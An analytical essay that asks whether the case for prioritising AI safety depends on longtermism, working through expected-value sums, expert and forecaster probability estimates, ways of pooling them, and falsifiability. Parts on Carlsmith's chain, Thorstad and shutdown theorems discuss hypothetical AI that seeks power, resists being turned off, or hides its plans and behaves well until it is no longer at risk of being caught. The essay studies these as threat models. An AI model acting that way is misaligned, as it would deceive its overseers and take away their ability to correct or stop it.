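# Does the case for prioritising AI safety rest on longtermism, and how far does it depend on estimates of existential risk?

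## What is being claimed, and the calculation behind it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It covers technical work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and policy work on how companies and countries should build them. Many of its supporters belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the uses of money and time that do the most good. Effective altruists have long called AI safety "longtermist". The label comes from the best-known argument for the work, which is that a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, or left it permanently powerless, would harm the people now alive and also prevent all the good lives that might have followed. Those future lives could vastly outnumber present ones.

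Some people who want AI safety to have priority think this argument is unnecessary. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, pointed out that for anyone under about fifty, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". People can object to that without any theory about the far future. He took his dates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, made much the same argument and thought it more urgent, because many people's forecasts had since moved to earlier dates.

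In July 2022 a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a 23-year-old man in Britain, applied this point to his own risk of death. He combined Cotra's dates with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's figure of a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, and compared the result with British mortality tables. He estimated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within thirty years and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. On these figures, if he dies within that time, there is a 41% chance that AI will be the cause.

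The 41% was his headline figure, but it is weaker than the 3.7%. One commenter objected that young people mostly die of different things from old people, so the same method makes buses look more important than Alzheimer's disease. The 3.7% matters more, if it holds up. It is slightly too high, because it includes AI deaths in years by which he might already have died of something else. A risk of that size is well worth worrying about, but the writer did not think it obviously made AI safety the best thing to work on for someone who gives no weight to creating future people. That would also depend on how much the work can achieve and what it costs. He did expect the case to hold once the long-term future counted for perhaps two to ten times as much as the present.

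The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, wrote in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024) that if adding happy people to the world is morally neutral, effective altruists are probably spending far too much on existential risk, since a major supposed benefit of the spending is that more happy people get to exist. Thornley argues against that neutrality, and thinks that if it is false they are probably spending far too little. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, replied under Alexander's post that people who care about the near term and people who care about the long term might agree for now on what to do, though he doubted it, and that any such agreement would be fragile. Someone whose concern is their own generation might decide that the danger is small compared with what a well-behaved AI could do for that generation, and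 start pushing to build it faster.

Part of this disagreement is about persuasion. Alexander and Herd were both mostly asking which framing persuades people who are not philosophers. But a framing can persuade people and still leave out a premise that the conclusion needs, so the popularity of either framing doesn't show what the case for prioritising AI safety requires.

### The terms

MacAskill defines longtermism in *'Longtermism'* (2019, revised 2021) as the view that making the far future go better is a key moral priority today. Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad also use the weaker wording for longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Someone can hold the weaker view and still think that malaria matters just as much as the far future.

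Strong longtermism is a stricter claim than longtermism. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines it by two conditions. In the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. Because the claim is comparative, it can be true even if the near-term benefits are large.

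Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction risk covers only the first of these. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three ways the second could happen: humanity might stagnate permanently before its technology matures, reach technological maturity in a dismal form that it cannot repair, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early.

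A global catastrophe is an event that kills billions of people, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at five billion deaths in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why the difference between such a catastrophe and extinction matters so much to longtermists. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the 99% war and extinction, because extinction also ends a history that might have run for a billion years. For someone who counts only the people now alive, most people are right, because the 99% war kills 99% of them and extinction kills only the remaining 1%.

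AI complicates this further because humanity could lose control of its future without going extinct. In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days*, MacAskill estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping some humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so AI systems would need only a slight motive to do it. Other commenters were less sure. One thought there were quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment, and another expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

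A longtermist may not care much which of them is right, since humanity loses control over the future either way, but an argument about people alive today depends heavily on the answer. The 23-year-old's 3.7% is his risk of death only if every existential catastrophe would kill him. If MacAskill is right, some of that 3.7% is a chance of living on under AI rule. It is hard to say how much, because a species can survive even when most of its members die. To use an estimate of existential risk in an argument about deaths, one first has to estimate how many people would die.

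The present-people case for AI safety counts only the interests of people alive now. It is easy to confuse with a person-affecting view, which is a little wider because it also counts people who will exist anyway, though it does not treat creating extra happy people as a benefit in itself. Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, describes the view as saying that, other things equal, we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to. He starts from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, which favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people, and argues against every version of the view.

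The choice of moral view can even affect whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI in six steps. The first five are forecasts about the technology and the people who build it, and the last is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that one could reject the last step by holding that the world is no better for containing people who would otherwise never have existed. That objection has some force against counting the loss of future generations as a harm, but it gives no reason to discount the deaths of people already alive.

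### The calculation

Longtermists and people who count only the present use the same sum:

$$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{p \times r \times V}{C}$$

Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of that risk the spending removes, *V* is the value at stake, and *C* is the cost.

The calculation gives an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town of 10,000 people lies below a dam that has a 10% chance of bursting and killing them all. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, although the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. If spending $1 million on concrete lowers the chance to 9%, expected deaths fall to 900. The town has then paid $10,000 per expected life saved, although the concrete will most likely make no difference to how many people die.

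Going from 10% to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 10%. Writers often say that some sum of money would "cut the risk by 1%" without saying which kind of reduction they mean. If the concrete achieves a 1% relative reduction, the chance of a burst falls only to 9.9%, the town saves ten lives in expectation, and the cost per life rises to $100,000. The two kinds of reduction differ more when the risk is smaller. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately assume a low 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe, so removing one hundredth of it is an absolute reduction of only 0.001 percentage points.

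Alexander's post contains a calculation of this kind. He reckoned that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, a millionth of about seven billion. Charities of the sort recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the cheapest reliable ways to save lives, would need some $30 million to save that many. So $30 million spent against the apocalypse does as well as the charities if it lowers the absolute risk by one in a million. At the same rate, $300 billion would have to lower it by a full percentage point. Alexander thought $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, but he offered no evidence for this, and his conclusion depends on it.

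His figure fixes only the product of *p* and *r*. Suppose $30 million removes one part in 1,000 of the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. The spending then matches the charities if the risk is 0.1%, the break-even risk, and beats them if it is higher. If the same money removes only one part in 100,000, the break-even risk rises to 10%, and many people who take AI seriously would put the risk below that. Two sides arguing over whether the risk is 1% or 10% therefore can't settle whether the spending is worthwhile unless they also say how much of the risk they think the money would remove.

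Longtermism affects the calculation through *V*. If only present people count, *V* is at most the remaining lives of everyone on Earth. A longtermist adds all the good lives that could come later. Alexander gave an example in which this changes the answer. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to somebody who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander admitted that he had to rig the numbers to get a tie, and he thought such cases would rarely come up in practice. He may be right about choices that involve a billion people and a certain outcome, but ties and near-ties can arise at any scale, and we need estimates of *r* and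 *C* to work out whether AI safety and the best charities are close.

Because the inputs multiply, a large one can make up for a small one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argues along these lines in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thinks the risks from advanced AI are so big and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they might affect. He would be less convinced if the risks were very small, because the argument would then depend on the value of lives that might never begin, which he has very mixed feelings about.

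### Three meanings of "prioritise"

The claim that AI safety should have priority may mean only that the world should spend more on it than it does now. To justify that, the benefit per dollar must meet the standard the spender already applies elsewhere, such as the amount a government will ordinarily pay to save a citizen's life. Shulman and Thornley think that many measures against catastrophe meet this standard even if future generations are not counted. Although Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, they also say only that present spending is clearly far below the best level. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the most valuable long-term projects.

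It may instead mean that AI safety ranks above the best other use of the same money. This is much harder to show, because the money could buy mosquito nets, which save a life for around $4,000. Thornley argues that if creating happy people were morally neutral, effective altruists would probably be overspending on existential risk, since they could have bought nets instead. This is consistent with what he and Shulman conclude about governments. The government of a rich country will ordinarily pay millions of dollars to save one life, so a project can be good value for the government even when a donor would do more good by buying nets.

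Some people mean that society should accept large sacrifices for safety. Shulman and Thornley object that a prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" by requiring governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in existential risk. The case based on benefits to people alive today cannot lead to that conclusion, because those same people would bear the sacrifices. A convinced longtermist need not accept it either. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is right.

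Alexander's warning that AI might kill you and everyone you know is a strong reason to spend more on AI safety than we do now. It does not by itself show that AI safety is a better use of money than mosquito nets, and it falls far short of justifying extreme sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Each of these conclusions has a different standard and needs its own argument, starting with an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

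## Choosing a probability of AI catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the relevant scale, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Researchers instead use two methods. Some break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the results. Others ask a group of people for their estimates and report the median.

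*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events.

### Multiplying the steps

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the following century at 10%. As Shulman and Thornley explain, he multiplied two judgements: a 50% chance that someone builds AI with human-level general abilities by 2120, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do.

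$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

Many people now expect such AI much sooner than Ord did, but raising the first factor to 100% would only double his result. Changing the second factor can make a much larger difference. Someone who agrees with Ord about when the technology will arrive, but puts the danger at 1% instead of 20%, gets a total of 0.5%. Nearly everything people argue about affects the second factor, including whether AI systems will end up with harmful goals and whether anyone could stop them if they did.

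Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes it apart. He describes six steps, all to happen by 2070, and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Hadshar, who wrote up a set of AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four figures:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform people in important domains: 65%.
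- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

These multiply to about 13.5%. The last two steps are that the problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's total was about 5%, which implies about 37% for the last two steps combined. He thought people had a fair chance of containing AI systems that had already done enormous harm, because a bad incident could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. He pointed out that accidents held back nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

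The young man in Britain used 7.9%, which is Carlsmith's total without the first step (5% divided by 65% is a little under 8%). But in May 2022, two months before that calculation, Carlsmith had added a note saying his total was now above 10%. If his first step stayed at 65%, the 7.9% becomes more than 15%, and the young man's 3.7% risk of death roughly doubles.

A well-known weakness of multiplying is that the total can depend on how many steps the story is divided into. If a story has six steps and someone gives each an 80% chance, the total is 26%. If they divide the same story into twelve steps and still give each one 80%, the total falls to 7%. Carlsmith discusses this problem. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so extra steps tend to lower the total. They may also set the probabilities of later steps too low, because they find it hard to imagine having learned that the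 earlier ones came true. Carlsmith's total is also a lower bound, because it leaves out catastrophes that happen by other routes. Guessing the final probability directly has a problem too, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen.

He has doubts in the other direction too. The story seemed to him a very specific vision of the future, and such visions are generally wrong. The people he talks to most about AI risk also tend to be worried about it already. His high-end estimates for the same chain gave an overall probability of about 40%. He wanted readers to treat the numbers as tentative, and offered them mainly so that people could find out which step they disagreed about. The chain works well for that purpose but is much less convincing as a measurement of the risk.

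### Asking the experts

The best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). It asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, and no respondent saw more than one version. One group of 1,321 gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A second group of 661 gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. A third group of 655 answered the first question for the next 100 years only, and their median was also 5%.

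The two results are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Presumably the mention of lost control brings a vivid scenario to mind. A median of 5% from this survey could easily have been 10% with slightly different wording. The form of the question also affected estimates of dates. Respondents who named the year by which AI had a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

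AI researchers are also not necessarily experts on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled machine-learning specialists had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. This may make their estimates too low, or the people who study those ideas may mostly be people who already found them convincing. Although the researchers' estimates were low, 70% of them in the 2023 survey thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did.

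The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to get more thoughtful answers. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events in the near future. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

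Hadshar reports that the median forecast among about thirty AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

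The sceptics doubted that AI could manage the logistics of killing everyone, including the millions who live in very remote places, or would have much reason to try. The worried side answered that there were many possible means, including engineered diseases, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Part of the gap also came from doubts about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so the two groups still differed by a factor of six.

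One reason to favour the superforecasters is their record of accuracy, though nobody knows whether skill at forecasting elections a year ahead carries over to a new technology in 2100. They also did better at predicting what others would say, and within both groups the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and talk to each other a lot. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

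### Newer estimates

All of those answers date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has changed a lot since. The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel's experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports median estimates of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

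The later estimate is lower than the 12% by 2100 that experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe of the same size. Different people answered, so this isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried, but it does count against the idea that fast progress in AI has pushed every expert estimate upwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If by then it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10%. For a reader with a firm view about how fast AI will progress, one of these numbers is a better starting point than the 5%. Even the more optimistic forecasters agreed that fast progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less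 time to adapt. Some of them expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. The median forecast of four leading models was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, well above the human experts' forecasts. These forecasts deserve some attention because one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, but the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

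Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the main question from the 2023 researcher survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. Kauk doubts that the models reached such close agreement independently. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of cases, and they probably all learned from much the same published figures. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may be because more capable models understand the danger better, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and Kauk does not claim to have shown this.

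Statements by famous individuals are of limited help in choosing a probability. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford, an economics writer, doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. That doubt is reasonable, but anyone who has to divide a budget still needs a number, and refusing to choose one usually means acting as if it were zero.

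### What each number measures

These are the main medians side by side.

| Source | Who answered | Event | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Kauk | 241 AI models, 2026 | The same | No date | 10% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
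| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI models, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 12.3% |

The event being forecast matters at least as much as the group forecasting it. In 2022, the same kind of expert gave a 3% probability for one event and 12% for another, both by the same date. Estimates of disempowerment are even harder to compare, because disempowerment may kill everyone or hardly anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need a separate explanation, since evidence that AI could do severe damage does not show that nobody would survive or recover.

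*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" outcomes: a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of such outcomes within five years if business went on as usual. Most of the difference between this result and the 2026 panel's 0.3% by 2030 comes from the definition, so a headline that set them side by side would greatly exaggerate the disagreement between experts.

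Survey organisers sometimes make this mistake themselves. According to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report on its panel after a reader noticed that a question had asked people to predict how others would judge an outcome, rather than to estimate the probability of the outcome.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard whose audience answered a reworded version of the researchers' question. Before the event began, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, and the new wording, the multiple-choice format and two years of AI progress may also have contributed to the difference.

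Of these estimates, the 2026 panel's best suit an argument about people alive today, because they concern deaths and come with dates. For someone who is now forty, the 2% by 2050 matters more than the 5% by 2100. Even these figures leave a wide range for the average person's risk of dying. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, that risk is about 0.5% if it would kill just over a tenth of humanity and 5% if it would kill everyone. A longtermist needs a probability that includes permanent disempowerment and excludes disasters from which humanity would recover.

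### The case for a low number

A simple argument for very low estimates starts from history. A commenter on the forum post *AI might kill everyone* noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. The commenter's own guess for humanity over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million. The record of past species is reasonable evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, but it provides very little evidence about a technology that no earlier species had. Someone reasoning the same way in 1940 would have seen no danger in nuclear weapons.

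Thorstad makes a much better case. He argues that instrumental convergence, the leading reason for expecting AI systems to seize power, is weaker than it looks. Instrumental convergence is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will try to get it. He doesn't offer a probability of catastrophe.

Thorstad points out that this argument treats separate claims as one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent may find something useful without being willing to pursue it at any cost. And an agent that seeks some power may want far less than it would need to disempower humanity. He says the argument supports a large existential risk only if it shows that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek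 that much power.

One argument for this is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad agrees that some will be, but an AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned in this sense without being dangerous. The usual examples of worse failures come from simple systems. One, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

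The other way is mathematical, and draws on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about agents that choose between options. In a much simplified case, an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room where it can move freely between two states, A and B. Suppose shutdown, A and B are worth 3, 1 and 0 to it, in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by entering the room. Since most ways of assigning the values favour staying on, one might expect most agents to resist being turned off.

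Thorstad's best objection replaces the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave but where it can move between many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the state the agent values most will be in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents should now choose Dreamland. Either there is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting the possible assignments of values is a poor guide to what an agent will want. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would probably not be fooled, but then the counting no longer supports the fear about shutdown either. The risk depends on which values training is likely to produce, just as a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street.

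I think this is right about the theorems, though "

most agents" was never the claim that Carlsmith needed. His fourth step requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. Thorstad could answer that if such systems are rare, people and better-behaved AI systems would have a good chance of stopping them, which lowers the fifth step instead.

The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan and explain what is wrong with it, but a power-seeking system would give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that such a system would have reason to hide its plans, and Carlsmith adds that it might behave well long after deployment, until the risk of being caught no longer outweighed the gain. The refusal is therefore evidence against the worry that AI systems will crudely misunderstand instructions, but it is little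 evidence about the motives of much more capable systems.

Other dangers don't depend on power-seeking. Sienicki and Sienicki list harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that leads companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems. They give no probability for any of these, and Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to them.

A reader persuaded by Thorstad might halve the probabilities of both the third and fourth steps in Carlsmith's chain, which would cut the total from 5% to about 1.3%. An estimate of 0.1% would be fifty times lower than Carlsmith's, and an argument that others have failed to prove their case can hardly justify that much confidence. Thorstad's argument supports an estimate nearer 1% than 10% for this one route to catastrophe.

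The mathematician Timothy Gowers started out as a sceptic. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now calls his arguments then "layer-1", meaning the sort that come to mind first and that others answered long ago. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

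A request from Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal and immediately left mathematical research for AI safety, changed Gowers's mind about studying the risk. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried to be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people to find out. He then read the main arguments, including a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that he found better than he had expected, but he remained too uncertain to argue for any particular position to his readers.

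He argues for the institute on the grounds that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. If he means a tenth of a percentage point, the sum is correct, and it doesn't depend on whether the risk is 5% or 30%. But his case depends on a reduction of that size, and a few mathematicians may not be able to achieve anything close to it.

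### Pooling the estimates

Someone who can't decide whom to believe may want to combine the estimates, and the method makes a large difference. Suppose four people whose judgement seems equally good put the probability of the same catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean adds the figures and divides by four:

$$\frac{0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50}{4} \approx 15.3\%$$

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

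$$\sqrt[4]{0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.027 = 2.7\%$$

The median, halfway between the two middle figures, is 5.5%.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the four estimates is correct but has no idea which. Each estimate then has a one in four chance of being correct, so the overall probability is their average. The mean also suits expected-value calculations, where doubling the probability doubles the benefit. Its drawback is that the highest estimate largely determines the result. The 50% estimate makes up more than four fifths of the total, and without it the mean drops to 3.7%.

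The geometric mean makes more sense if all four are making rough guesses at the same thing and tend to be wrong by some factor, as people are when they multiply uncertain steps. An estimate that is ten times too high then cancels out one that is ten times too low. A single very high estimate raises the geometric mean less than it raises the arithmetic mean, but a single very low one can reduce it a lot. If the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to about 0.8%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero.

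In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that when estimates are spread over several orders of magnitude, people should move towards the lower end of what they already believe. He also wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That spending makes sense even for someone who prefers the arithmetic mean. In the example, three of the four people think the risk is 10% or less, but most of the expected deaths come from the possibility that the fourth is right, so it would be very valuable to learn whether that person is wrong.

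No method of averaging can make up for a lack of independence between estimates. If the four people have read the same books and one another's blogs, their estimates provide less evidence than four independent ones would. Similarly, the agreement of Kauk's 241 models amounts to fewer than 241 independent pieces of evidence.

The choice of average can decide whether to spend the money. In the earlier example, $30 million spent on AI safety breaks even at a 10% risk of catastrophe if it removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. The spending is worthwhile using the arithmetic mean of 15.3%, but not using the geometric mean of 2.7%. If the money removes one part in 1,000, the break-even risk is 0.1%, and both averages are well above it.

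## Checking whether the risk claims can be tested

Critics of AI safety often complain that estimates of existential risk are "unfalsifiable", meaning that nobody can check them. If they are right, averaging the estimates does not make them reliable. The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation could refute it.

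The complaint could apply to three inputs in the calculation: the probability of catastrophe, the size of the future that a catastrophe would cut off, and the share of the risk that spending removes. Someone who counts only people alive now doesn't need an estimate of the size of the future, so criticising that estimate weakens only the longtermist case.

Most recent critics dispute the estimated probability of existential catastrophe from AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the theory behind the most pessimistic forecasts makes no predictions about the AI systems people can examine today. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they say at the start that their critics think their work will destroy the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the figures themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities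 are too unreliable to inform policy*, are milder. They accept that good evidence could in principle support such a probability, but think there is currently far too little to justify restrictive laws.

Critics of longtermism who follow Popper mainly criticise claims about the size of the future. Claims about the effect of money get the least attention, although they may be the hardest of the three to check.

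### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a decade and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The worried forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance, and the sceptic had given it 99.9%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another:

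$$\frac{0.9}{0.999} \approx 0.90$$

The ratio of 0.90 is close to 1, the value at which the observation would favour neither forecaster. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the worried forecaster a 47% chance of being right. After fifty quiet years, that chance would fall to 37%. It would take almost 290 quiet years for the evidence to favour the sceptic by 20 to 1.

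Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do very little to confirm the sceptic's 0.1% estimate or to refute the worried forecaster's higher one. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the worried forecaster by 100 to 1, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Harford makes the same point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made forecasting more rigorous by tying predictions to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting.

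Bolder claims are easier to test. If someone gave a 99% chance of catastrophe within the decade, ten years without one would count against that estimate by about 100 to 1. Survival can't test the moderate estimates that most experts give.

Popper's standard fits probabilities badly in any case, because a 10% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. People trust weather forecasters because they make thousands of forecasts, and it rains on about a tenth of the days when they said 10%. The next decade will happen only once, so forecasts about it can't be checked this way. But people can still reason about one-off events by examining the steps that would lead to them and the evidence on each step. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they deny that anyone has done it well enough for AI.

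### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deriving the probability from a well-supported theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's good judgement. The first two work well together for asteroid risk. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because the uncertainty is about future technology and how people will govern it.

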